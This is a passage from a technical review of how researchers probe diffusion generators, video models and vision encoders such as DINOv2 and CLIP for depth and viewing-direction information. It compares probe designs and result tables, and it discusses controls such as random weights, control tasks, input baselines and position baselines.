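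For generated pictures, the simplest check is to train the probe on one estimator's labels and score it on another's. The probe then gets no credit for mistakes that only the first estimator makes. Agreement between estimators also gives an estimate of label quality. If two estimators are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their maps equals the highest R² a probe could reach. With three estimators, they don't need to be equally accurate. The limit for the first one is

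r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second, and so on. If the three correlations are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the limit is 0.94.

These calculations require all the maps to use the same kind of depth, since comparing a map of distance with a map of inverse depth lowers the correlation even if both are perfect. They also give values that are too high if the estimators share the same errors. MoGe-3 and Marigold V2 seem to be a reasonable pair, since the first builds on DINOv2 and the second on the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit. But both learned partly from HyperSim, so they may have picked up the same noise around thin objects. Marigold V2 would also be a poor choice for testing a generator from the Qwen-Image family.

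Researchers can also compare the probe with human judgements of which of two marked points is nearer. With 1,000 independent pairs and 90% agreement, the standard error is about one percentage point. In many of the pairs, both points should be in the background, because a probe that only separates foreground from background can order most other pairs correctly. People have biases too, some of which estimators share, so agreement among people, estimator and probe doesn't prove that the depth order is right.

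Finally, researchers should mark different types of region, such as the main object, the background, edges, and glass or mirrors, before looking at the probe's output, and report a score for each. Depth varies less within a region than across a whole picture, but the label errors may be just as large, which lowers the highest possible R². For example, if true depth has a variance of 1 in the whole picture but only 0.1 in the background, and the label error has a variance of 0.05 in both, the highest possible R² is 0.95 for the picture and 0.67 for the background. A lower R² in the background therefore doesn't by itself show that the generator represents depth less accurately there, so researchers should compare each score with the limit for its own region.

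## Choosing and scoring the probe

Chen and colleagues' probe computed one weighted sum at each image position to reproduce a whole depth map. Other researchers have asked simpler questions or used probes with far more weights. These choices can reverse a conclusion. CLIP scores 99.2% in one depth test on NYUv2 photographs but comes last in another on the same dataset.

### Asking which region is farther

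*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* reduces depth to the yes-no question of whether region A has a greater average depth than region B. The regions are objects and surfaces whose outlines come with the NYUv2 photographs, and the correct answers come from depth camera measurements. The researchers trained on 400 photographs and tested on 24,880 pairs of regions from 654 others. They left out regions smaller than 100 pixels. They also left out pairs whose average depths differed by less than a factor of 1.2, because people find these hard to judge too.

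For each region, they averaged the activation vectors of all its pixels, which gives one vector per region, v_A and v_B. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between "yes" and "no" cases, then computes

score = w · (v_A − v_B) + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive.

This probe is more similar to Chen and colleagues' than it looks. Since w · (v_A − v_B) equals w · v_A − w · v_B, the classifier in effect gives each region one number and compares the two. With the weights (1, −2) from the lamp example, the lamp gets −2, the chair −1 and the wall 1, which is the correct order. Apart from a rescaling of the vectors, each region's number is also the average of a weighted sum computed at each of its pixels. The main differences are that this probe is trained only on the order of the regions and that it uses the outlines to determine which pixels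 belong together.

The researchers ran the test on Stable Diffusion and four other networks. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, DINOv1 is the predecessor of DINOv2, and VQGAN is an autoregressive image generator, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece. The table gives the AUC for depth and for a second question, whether two regions lie on perpendicular planes. The middle column is an estimate of how many pairs each probe orders correctly.

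| Model | Depth (AUC) | Pairs in the right order (estimate) | Perpendicular planes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.7% | 97% | 82.1% |
| Stable Diffusion | 99.6% | 97% | 86.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 99.2% | 96% | 71.8% |
| DINOv1 | 97.1% | 91% | 71.3% |
| VQGAN | 91.8% | 84% | 62.0% |

The estimates are lower than the AUC because the AUC measures how often a "yes" pair scores higher than a "no" pair, not how often the probe orders the two regions in a pair correctly. Suppose the probe gives a "yes" pair −0.1 and a "no" pair −0.5. The negative score means it has put the first pair in the wrong order, but the comparison still counts as correct because −0.1 is higher than −0.5. If the scores are normally distributed and those of the two kinds of pair mirror each other around zero, an AUC of 99.2% means that about one pair in 23 is in the wrong order.

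The top scores in the depth column are also too close to rank the models. If each test photograph provided only one independent pair, the standard error of an AUC of 99.6% would be about 0.25 percentage points. If all 24,880 pairs were independent, it would be 0.04 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these, so the 0.1-point gap between DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion gives no reason to prefer either.

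A score this close to its maximum is saturated, so a better model can't score much higher. The question about perpendicular planes leaves more room for scores to differ. OpenCLIP trails Stable Diffusion by only 0.4 points on depth but by 14.2 points on planes, so their similar depth scores don't mean that the two networks represent geometry equally well.

Harder pairs would make the depth question more informative. People may struggle when depths differ by less than a factor of 1.2, but a depth camera can reliably distinguish much smaller differences. At four metres, a difference of 5% is 20 centimetres, several times the sensor error of 3.6 centimetres calculated earlier. Researchers could report accuracy for each range of depth ratios to show where each model starts to fail.

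### Predicting a whole depth map

El Banani and colleagues used a more demanding test, which requires the probe to predict the depth at every pixel. Their probe is a small convolutional network modelled on the final part of the depth estimator DPT. It combines activations from three stages of the network under test.

For NYUv2, the probe divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 equal bins, each about four centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that a pixel falls in each bin. The predicted depth is

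depth = Σ p_k · c_k

where p_k is the probability of bin k and c_k is the depth at its centre. With only three bins, centred at 1, 2 and 4 metres, and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the prediction would be 0.2 + 1 + 1.2 = 2.4 metres.

The researchers trained the probes on 24,231 NYUv2 pictures, about 60 times as many as in the region test. They also tested on NAVI, a set of photographs of single objects. Probes trained to predict depth in metres on NAVI learned each object's average depth but none of its shape. The researchers therefore rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest.

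The table shows some of the results. ViT (vision transformer) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) are network designs. All the transformers are "base" size except MiDaS, for which the researchers used a larger version because the base-size versions perform much worse when the image size changes.

| Model | Learned from | NYUv2, within a factor of 1.25 | NYUv2, RMSE | NAVI, within a factor of 1.25 |
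|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 93.4% | 0.33 m | 68.8% |
| DeiT III | Category labels | 86.9% | 0.42 m | 59.7% |
| iBOT | Pictures alone | 85.0% | 0.45 m | 55.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Generating pictures | 82.6% | 0.48 m | 51.9% |
| MiDaS | Depth maps | 78.7% | 0.53 m | 58.5% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | Captions | 78.1% | 0.53 m | 45.2% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 67.9% | 0.66 m | 36.3% |
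| CLIP, ViT | Captions | 52.1% | 0.95 m | 25.0% |

El Banani and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a close second to DINOv2. Their results for the direction surfaces face roughly fit that ranking. On NYUv2, the probe was within 11.25 degrees of the true direction for 58% of pixels with Stable Diffusion and 62% with DINOv2. Their depth results don't fit it, since DeiT III and iBOT did better than Stable Diffusion on both datasets.

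The settings may have lowered Stable Diffusion's results somewhat. The researchers read its activations with almost no noise added, which worked best in their trials, but *CleanDIFT* found that linear probes predicted depth better at moderate noise. The researchers also ran the network only once per picture, while the region test averaged eight runs. They used a single run to be fair to the other models, which could also be averaged over several crops of a picture.

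A low probe score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks depth information. MiDaS is a depth estimator, so its activations contain information about depth, yet its probe did worse than Stable Diffusion's on NYUv2. This is probably because the NYUv2 test measures depth in metres, while MiDaS was trained with a loss that ignores scale. On NAVI, where absolute size doesn't matter, MiDaS did better than Stable Diffusion.

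### Why CLIP does well in one test and badly in the other

Using features from the standard CLIP transformer, El Banani and colleagues' probe estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for only 52% of pixels, but within a factor of 1.56 for 82% and a factor of 1.95 for 94%. Most of its errors are therefore too small to make a nearby chair look farther away than the opposite wall.

A rough calculation shows how much of this inaccuracy an ordering score hides. If the errors in log depth are normally distributed, the 52% implies a typical error of about 32%, while DINOv2's 93% implies about 12%. Suppose a probe estimates the depth of two regions with independent errors of that size. The chance that it orders them correctly is

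Φ(ln r / (σ√2))

where r is the ratio of the true depths, σ is the typical error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also gives the AUC that would result if every pair had the same ratio.

| Ratio of depths | 12% error: right order | 12% error: AUC | 32% error: right order | 32% error: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 86% | 94% | 66% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 81% | 90% |
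| 2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

AUC distinguishes the two probes only on close pairs. On pairs that differ by a factor of two or more, their AUCs are nearly the same, although one probe's errors are almost three times as large as the other's.

The test set probably contains many pairs with ratios below 2, so independent errors of 32% would give an AUC lower than OpenCLIP's 99.2%. But errors within a picture are not independent. If a probe makes the whole room 30% too deep, every distance is wrong but every pair is still in the right order. Averaging over a region also cancels many errors at single pixels. The region test also helps the probe by supplying the outlines of objects, such as the edges of a chair, which a blurry depth map loses.

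The two studies also used different networks. The region test used a much larger OpenCLIP transformer, with 48 layers, and the researchers chose the layer that performed best on validation pictures. El Banani and colleagues mostly tested smaller versions and probed all of them at fixed stages.

Learning from captions does not by itself explain the low score for the depth map, either. El Banani and colleagues compared two CLIP models trained on the same captioned pictures, one a transformer and one a ConvNeXt. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 was 52% for the transformer, 78% for the ConvNeXt, and 82% for a ConvNeXt trained with more varied versions of each picture. They could not find a single factor that explains the difference, because among networks trained on category labels, the transformer did better than the ConvNeXt.

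These results are compatible. OpenCLIP's activations contain enough information to rank outlined regions by distance, while the standard CLIP transformers' activations don't contain enough for this probe to predict an accurate depth map. El Banani and colleagues prefer to predict whole maps because they think this task is less open to shortcuts based on what an object is. A probe that has learned that windows are usually farther away than tables can answer many yes-no questions, but it can't work out the slope of a table from that knowledge.

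### Reading depth from video

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* uses an even larger probe, which passes the activations for four video frames through four transformer blocks. Each block exchanges information first between positions within each frame, then across all the frames. Separate output stages predict a depth map for each frame, the positions of the visible points in one shared coordinate system, and the camera's movement.

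The labels come from VGGT, so they may have the bias toward DINOv2 described earlier. The researchers rescaled each scene to a standard size before measuring errors, so the depth errors in this table are not in metres. CO3Dv2 contains videos that each circle a single object, while DL3DV contains large, cluttered scenes.

| Model | Type | Depth error, DL3DV | Point error, DL3DV (times 10) | Depth error, CO3Dv2 |
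|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.323 | 1.051 | 0.151 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video generator | 0.445 | 1.306 | 0.196 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.514 | 1.379 | 0.145 |
| DINOv2 | Image model | 0.534 | 2.814 | 0.209 |
| Aether | Video generator | 0.574 | 1.566 | 0.249 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.608 | 1.748 | 0.231 |
| V-JEPA | Video model | 0.613 | 1.576 | 0.214 |

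On DL3DV, the best generator had a much lower depth error than Fast3R, although Fast3R was trained on 3D data. Fast3R was slightly better on CO3Dv2, which was part of its training data.

How DINOv2 compares with the video generators depends on which error is scored. DINOv2 has a lower depth error than CogVideoX and Aether on both datasets, but on DL3DV it has the highest point error of any model. Placing points from different frames in one coordinate system requires knowing how the camera moved between them. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to estimate that movement itself. A researcher who reported only point errors would conclude that all four video generators represent scenes better than DINOv2, when only two of them represent depth better.

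### Linear and nonlinear probes

The main argument for a linear probe is that it can compute very little. A weighted sum cannot recognize a chair or store the usual size of chairs, so if it produces accurate depth, the network must already have done most of the computation. A large probe may do that computation itself. The video study calls its probe shallow, but if its blocks have the usual transformer design, they contain about 100 million weights, compared with 3,073 for a linear probe on one layer of FLUX.2.

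Linear probes also need fewer training images, and methods such as least squares give one best solution, so two researchers with the same data get the same probe. The probe's weights define a single direction in activation space, which makes the activations easy to edit.

El Banani and colleagues object that a network need not store depth linearly. They argue that a linear probe makes sense for categories, because a good representation should separate cats from dogs with a simple boundary, but they see no reason to expect the same for distance. They add that a network may spread depth information over several layers.

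An example shows what is at stake. The distance to a person is

Z = f · H / h

where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the person's real height and h is their height in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.8 metres tall who appears 450 pixels tall is four metres away, and so is a child 1.2 metres tall who appears 300 pixels tall. Suppose one layer stores H and h as two separate numbers. No weighted sum can divide one by the other, so a linear probe would do poorly, while a small neural network could learn the division and predict depth well.

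Someone who accepts only linear probes would say that this layer contains only the quantities needed to calculate depth and that the probe did the calculation. By El Banani and colleagues' standard, the layer would count as encoding depth. Examining the network's next layer doesn't show which view is right. That layer starts with weighted sums, so it can use linearly readable depth immediately, but it also contains nonlinear steps that could do the division.

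The form of the labels matters as well. If the layer stored the logarithms of H and h instead, then

log Z = log f + log H − log h

and a linear probe would recover log depth exactly, though not depth in metres. Before concluding that a layer doesn't encode depth linearly, researchers should therefore try depth, inverse depth and log depth as labels.

In *DAG* (2022), Kim and colleagues used nonlinear probes, small neural networks that read depth from a diffusion model's activations, to guide generation. For that purpose, an accurate depth map matters more than whether the generator or the probe did the last step of the computation. Chen and colleagues succeeded with a linear probe, which takes only a weighted sum of activations, and this supports a stronger claim about how the network stores depth. But they tested a different generator, so their result doesn't show that a linear probe would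 have worked on Kim and colleagues' model.

Information may be spread over several layers, which is a separate issue from linearity. *VG3R* (2026), which presents a version of the video generator Wan2.1 retrained to reconstruct scenes, gives some indirect evidence of this. When the part that predicts camera movement received activations from only the last layer, instead of from the last layer and two earlier ones, the error in camera rotation rose from 3.8 to 7.8 degrees on one test set. A researcher can allow for this by joining the vectors from several layers and still fitting a linear probe to them.

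### Reporting results for several probe sizes

Since no single size is right, the most informative approach is to train several probes on the same activations, from a weighted sum to a network with several layers, and report all the scores. The following R² values are invented, but they show what a single size would miss:

| Probe | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer | 0.75 | 0.68 |
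| Several layers | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Together, the scores show that depth is easy to read from layer A, while a probe has to do more computation to recover it from layer B. The two layers would look the same if we used only the largest probe, and layer B would seem to contain little information about depth if we used only the linear one.

The video study includes a partial version of this check. The researchers halved the width of their probe, which cuts the number of weights in its transformer blocks to about a quarter, and repeated the DL3DV test on four models:

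| Model | Depth error, original probe | Depth error, smaller probe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.323 | 0.374 | 16% |
| Fast3R | 0.514 | 0.572 | 11% |
| DINOv2 | 0.534 | 0.623 | 17% |
| V-JEPA | 0.613 | 0.657 | 7% |

The ranking stayed the same, and WAN's lead is so large that it would probably still lead with a much smaller probe. The order of DINOv2 and V-JEPA is less certain, because the gap between them shrank from 0.079 to 0.034. Even the smaller probe has about 25 million weights, so we can infer little from these results about how a linear probe would perform.

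The researchers also trained a larger network, a full-size VGGT, on frozen WAN activations. Its depth error on DL3DV was 0.319, almost the same as the four-block probe's 0.323. Beyond a certain size, adding more layers brought little further improvement, at least with this amount of training data.

Like the size of the probe, the number of training pictures matters, because a probe that needs 20,000 pictures to read depth may be learning much of the task from them. The VGGT trained on WAN activations usually needed less than 10% of the training videos to beat a standard VGGT trained on all of them, which is a better measure of how accessible the information is than the final scores alone. Researchers should state how many weights the probe has, which layers it reads and how many pictures it learned from, and ideally show how the score changes with each.

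### Comparing generators with other models

In all three studies, at least one model that doesn't generate pictures did about as well as a generator or better. DINOv2 matched Stable Diffusion in the region test and clearly beat it in El Banani and colleagues' test. DeiT III, which was trained only to classify pictures, also beat Stable Diffusion. VQGAN came last in the region test even though it generates pictures. Finding readable depth in a generator is therefore informative about that generator, but it is weak evidence that learning to generate pictures is an especially good way to learn about depth.

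The results also don't establish that DINOv2's training method is better. Its developers selected its training pictures partly by their similarity to existing datasets, including NYUv2, which may have helped it in both tests that used NYUv2 photographs. It also led on NAVI, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain its results. VQGAN learned from a much smaller collection of pictures than Stable Diffusion, so its low score may have little to do with how it generates pictures.

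The ranking also changes when the test involves more than one view. El Banani and colleagues matched points between two photographs of the same object by finding the most similar activations, without training a probe. When the viewpoints were less than 30 degrees apart, about 91% of the matches were correct for both Stable Diffusion and DINOv2. When they were 90 to 120 degrees apart, 11% were correct for Stable Diffusion and 32% for DINOv2. A network can therefore allow accurate depth predictions for each picture without representing the same surface consistently from different sides.

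However, the video study suggests that matching points between views may be an unfair test of diffusion models. Researchers usually add random noise before reading these models' activations, so the same point can have different activations in two frames even if a probe could recover its position from both. In that study, DINOv2 matched points between views very well but had the highest error when a probe had to reconstruct the scene.

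A fair test of whether generation teaches depth would be to train the same network on the same pictures with different objectives. El Banani and colleagues considered this too expensive for large models. The closest comparison is in *VG3R*, where the researchers trained two copies of one network to predict depth from video, using the same data and the same number of steps. One copy started from the weights of the video generator and the other from random weights. They scored the reconstructed scenes from 0 to 100 by how closely their points matched the real surfaces, to within five centimetres. The copy that started from the generator scored 75.3, and the other 45.9. Learning to generate video helped, but the comparison doesn't include a copy pretrained in another way, such as with DINOv2's method. Because the researchers retrained the network, the result also doesn't show how much depth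 information the generator's activations contained beforehand.

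## Controls: is the depth supplied by the probe, the input or the scene layout?

A probe can predict depth well on new pictures even if the generator contributes little. The probe may have learned the task from its labels, the depth may already have been easy to read in the input, or the probe may mainly have learned that the bottom of a picture tends to show something near. To test these explanations, researchers repeat the probing without the generator's contribution and measure how much of the score remains.

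### The probe may have learned the task

Researchers most often estimate what the generator's training added by training a new probe on a copy of the network with random weights. In Chen and colleagues' test, this roughly doubled the depth error. A random network still passes on much of the picture in scrambled form, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a standard random layer is "closer to invertible than it might appear". Some depth cues survive the scrambling, so the probe can still beat guessing.

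Random weights with the same spread as the trained ones make a better comparison than the weights a network has before training. In the design from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, every block starts training by passing on its input unchanged, so an untrained copy would have the same activations in every layer. Random weights can also change the size of the activations, so the single learning rate that Chen and colleagues used may have put the random network at a disadvantage.

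Researchers can also replace the activations with random numbers, which measures how much a probe can memorize. If a linear probe has p weights and trains on n positions, pure noise lets it account for this share of the variation in its training labels, on average:

expected R² = p / (n − 1)

With 3,072 weights and 4,096 positions, that ratio is 0.75. The same probe would be useless on new pictures, so the comparison only makes sense on the training data. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) ran this comparison on two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 320 numbers per position. The probe divided a scene into labelled regions and was scored on their overlap with the true regions. After 30 training steps, the real activations scored between 0.36 and 0.65, while random numbers scored about 0.08. The probe was therefore not just memorizing, but this doesn't show how well it would do on new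 scenes.

Another check keeps the real activations and shuffles the labels. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance on the test pictures, something other than the intended property is helping it, such as photographs of the same room in both the training and test sets. *Beyond the Training Cameras* repeated the shuffle 100 times for a probe of viewing direction. The average R² on new scenes was 0.000, compared with 0.713 for the real labels. No shuffle seems to have matched the real score, since the reported p-value of 0.0099 is 1/101, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give.

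### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the labels with ones that a probe can learn only by memorizing. They were studying whether a language model's activations contain each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They then defined

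selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large one also memorizes random labels very well. Its extra 0.1 points over the linear probe are therefore weak evidence about the language model. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a common way to limit memorization by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

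A control task for depth needs to assign random values to something that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. It could use object categories. Suppose a random draw gives lamps the number 3 and walls the number 2. Because 3 is greater than 2, the control answer to "is the lamp farther away than the wall?" is yes in every picture, wherever the lamp stands. With many categories, a probe can answer such questions only by recognizing objects and memorizing the number for each category.

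Suppose a linear probe gets 95% of the real depth questions right and 65% of the control questions. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 30 points. If a larger probe gets 97% and 93%, its selectivity is only 4 points. The larger probe may have memorized how far away each kind of object usually is, so we should not attribute its two extra points on the real questions to the network.

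Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have scored well on the first layer because individual words were easier to identify there.

However, a high control score can also come from the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped when its probe read a random model, so the trained activations must have made memorizing easier. A generator that clearly separates chairs from lamps would also make the depth control easier, and its selectivity would fall even if it represented depth perfectly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks also differ from the real task.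 A word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, and a chair can be near or far, but the control label never changes.

Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking generators. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used a control version of a spatial task to test probes on a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures). The probes scored only 23% to 25% on the control version, which suggests they memorized little.

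### The input may already contain the depth

Random weights and control tasks don't show whether the depth was already easy to read before the generator processed the picture. A probe on the pixels, the latent or the first layer's input can show this, but researchers need to match what the probes can see. For a layer of Stable Diffusion with 16 by 16 positions, each position corresponds to:

- 3,072 colour values, from a block of 32 by 32 pixels
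- 64 latent values, from a block of 4 by 4 latent positions
- 1,280 activations

The latent probe has far fewer weights than the activation probe, and its input covers only its own block, while the activations can contain information from the whole picture. Adding the surrounding blocks to form a 5-by-5 square raises the latent probe's input to 1,600 values and makes the comparison fairer.

Noise makes a single latent position an especially weak baseline. At timestep 500, the picture has a weight of 0.53 and the noise 0.85. If a network averages 256 latent positions that all show the same plain wall, the noise shrinks by a factor of 16, to about 0.05, while the picture's weight stays at 0.53. Part of the generator's advantage over a raw latent may therefore come from averaging, which requires no knowledge of depth. Blurring the latent before probing it would show how much of the advantage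 comes from averaging.

A good score on the input doesn't invalidate the test. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes video-language models, calls its input layer "a measured baseline to be exceeded, not a null". In the same paper, a probe fitted to simple statistics of brightness, contrast and motion scored between 0.58 and 0.66, and even the weakest model result was 0.16 above its own baseline. For depth, a similar baseline could use brightness, colour, sharpness and fine texture, since distant regions are often hazy or blurred.

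The most demanding comparison is with a small depth network trained from scratch on the noisy latents. It should get the same pictures, labels and noise level as the probe, which would avoid the unfairness of Chen and colleagues' comparison with MiDaS.

With enough training pictures, a small network may eventually match the probe, so researchers should compare them at several training-set sizes. Suppose the probe reaches an R² of 0.72 from 246 pictures, while the small network reaches 0.30 from the same pictures and needs 20,000 to match the probe. The generator's activations would then replace a large amount of depth training, which is good evidence that the generator has already done much of the processing needed to estimate depth. If the small network reached 0.70 from the same 246 pictures, we could infer little about the generator from the probe's score.

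### The scene's layout may be enough

Floors lie low in a picture and near the camera, so a predictor can do fairly well without looking at the picture at all. Eigen and colleagues measured this by averaging the depth maps of all their training pictures and predicting that average for every test picture. They compared it with Make3D, an earlier depth estimator, and with their own network:

| | Average map | Make3D | Eigen and colleagues' network |
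|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, within a factor of 1.25 | 42% | 45% | 61% |
| NYUv2, log error ignoring scale | 0.304 | 0.325 | 0.219 |
| KITTI, within a factor of 1.25 | 56% | 60% | 69% |
| KITTI, log error ignoring scale | 0.359 | 0.327 | 0.246 |

On indoor scenes, the average map did better than Make3D when the researchers ignored overall scale. The probe that El Banani and colleagues trained on the standard CLIP transformer predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 52% of NYUv2 pixels. That is only about ten percentage points more than the average map, although the two tests may differ in detail.

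Researchers can also calculate R² against the average map instead of a single average depth:

R² beyond position = 1 − (probe's squared error / average map's squared error)

For Eigen and colleagues' network on NYUv2, this gives 1 − 0.219² / 0.304², or about 0.48. The correction could also matter for Chen and colleagues' probe, which left about 22% of the variation unexplained. If an average map explained 40% of the variation in their labels, the R² beyond position would be 1 − 0.22 / 0.60, or 0.63.

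Questions about which of two points is nearer have the same problem. In *Single-Image Depth Perception in the Wild*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2016) found that always choosing the lower point agrees with human judgements 85.8% of the time. When they used pairs at the same height, choosing the point closer to the centre still agreed 71.4% of the time. The advantage disappeared only when the two points were at the same height and equally far from the centre, one on each side. The left point was nearer in 50.03% of those pairs.

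Researchers can also keep all the pairs and score them in two groups. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) does this for vision-language models, separating pairs in which the farther object appears higher from pairs in which it appears lower. Suppose the farther object appears higher in 86% of the pairs, and a probe gets 97% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, even though it does no better than chance when the farther object appears lower.

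In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) calls the difference between the two accuracies the shortcut gap. Dan built rendered scenes in which the misleading and helpful cases are equally common. Three commercial vision-language models had gaps of 18 to 37 percentage points over five spatial relations, and 7 to 29 points after Dan removed two relations with confounded test cases.

### Position codes in the activations

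A linear probe computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it can use an average layout only if the activations encode where in the picture they come from. Stable Diffusion's activations do encode this. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025), Jonas Loos and Lorenz Linhardt added a little noise to 500 photographs from five categories, recorded the activations, and trained a linear probe to predict the row and column of each activation vector.

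On new photographs, the probe was right more than 90% of the time in the blocks around the middle of the U-Net. The grid is small there, which leaves fewer possible answers, but these blocks still did better when the researchers made the answers equally coarse for all blocks. They include the second decoder block, which is roughly where depth was easiest to read in the region test on Stable Diffusion, so position may explain part of the advantage there.

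Loos and Linhardt also found that activation vectors at the corners are unusually similar to one another, even in different pictures. To rule out an effect of content, they compared vectors for the same part of a photograph when it lay at the edge and when it didn't. The corners are only 4 of the 256 positions in a 16 by 16 grid, so they can't change a depth score much. Leaving out the outermost ring of positions would be a simple check.

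Another anomaly could matter more for depth. In about a quarter of the pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had small patches, mostly 2 by 2 positions, with very large activations. These could make a linear probe predict extreme values. Loos and Linhardt warn that the patches may harm depth estimation, but they did not test depth.

Newer generators have similar position codes. *StyleID++* (2026), a paper on style transfer, found a strong dependence on image coordinates in both FLUX and SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes positional bias in the DINO family, the usual comparison models. Every network in a comparison therefore needs a position baseline.

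These findings show that position is readable but don't establish whether it influences depth. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) comes closer to testing that influence, though in a different kind of model. The researchers left the picture unchanged but mirrored the internal codes for each patch's vertical position. Depth answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther" changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than the other answers.

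Researchers can subtract the average depth at each position from the labels before training the probe, so that position alone no longer predicts the labels. A probe might still learn one layout for streets and another for kitchens, so a stricter baseline would use a separate average depth map for each type of scene.

Another option is to swap labels between pictures, keeping each label at the same position. This preserves the average layout but breaks the link with the individual picture, so a probe trained on the swapped labels shows how well it can do from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design on language models, where position means place in a chain of reasoning. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the swapped ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

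### Testing outside the range of training cameras

Measurable features of a picture, such as apparent size and shadows, also reveal a lot about a scene. Peize Ding's *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tests whether a probe does more than combine a few such measurements. It studies viewing direction, the horizontal angle from which the camera looks at a pair of objects.

Each rendered scene contains a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves, the software adjusts the camera's aim and focal length so that the spheres' centres stay at the same two pixels. Their positions therefore give no information about the direction, but their apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the floor still change.

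Ding averaged the activations in a small square at the centre of each sphere and trained linear probes to predict the cosine and sine of the angle. For example, an output of (0.5, 0.87) means 60 degrees. Ding trained the probes on 33 scenes, with the camera on six circular paths. Ding used another seven scenes to choose the layer and noise level, and eight more for testing. Random guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

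For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and positions. The test cameras moved along four elliptical paths, parts of which lay far from any training camera. A view counted as within coverage if its distance to the nearest training camera was less than 0.25 times the distance between the spheres, and as outside coverage if it was at least 0.5 times that distance. There were 200 views within coverage and 203 outside it.

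| Average error in degrees | Within coverage | Outside coverage | Same probe on the model's input, within coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (diffusion transformer) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion transformer) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (diffusion transformer) | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 |
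| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| Measured geometry, neural network | 2.4 | 63.4 | – |

Within coverage, the measurements predict the direction as well as the models' activations do, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished the two. Outside coverage, predictions from the measurements fail, while predictions from the activations of seven of the eight models still have errors of only 6 to 8 degrees. The error for Stable Diffusion 3 is larger, at 22 degrees, but still far smaller than the error from the measurements. Probes on the models' inputs are much less accurate even within coverage, so the networks must have made the direction easier to read.

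This is strong evidence against the set of measurements Ding tried. It doesn't rule out every explanation based on image features, because that set left out the floor pattern and the shading on the spheres, and another set might work outside coverage too. The test also can't separate the effect of camera elevation from the effect of being outside coverage, because every view outside coverage had an elevation that did not occur in training at a similar viewing direction.

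The result also depends on the type of object. With cylinders instead of spheres, the error outside coverage rose to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. With scanned household objects, it was over 90 degrees for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, but 14 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The error for the measurements on these objects was 42 degrees.

Ding also tested whether the same two directions in activation space encode the viewing angle in every scene. In PixArt-α, they accounted for 71% of the view-to-view variation in the difference between the two spheres' activations in new scenes. The prompt hardly mattered, since an empty prompt also gave 71% and a description of the spheres gave 72%. But for the scanned objects, no model had a code that was shared across scenes, and each pair of objects had its own code instead.

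Ding used the same random noise for all views of a scene. With new noise for each view, the 71% fell to 34%. Each generated picture normally has its own noise, so a test with shared noise probably makes the property look easier to read than it usually is.

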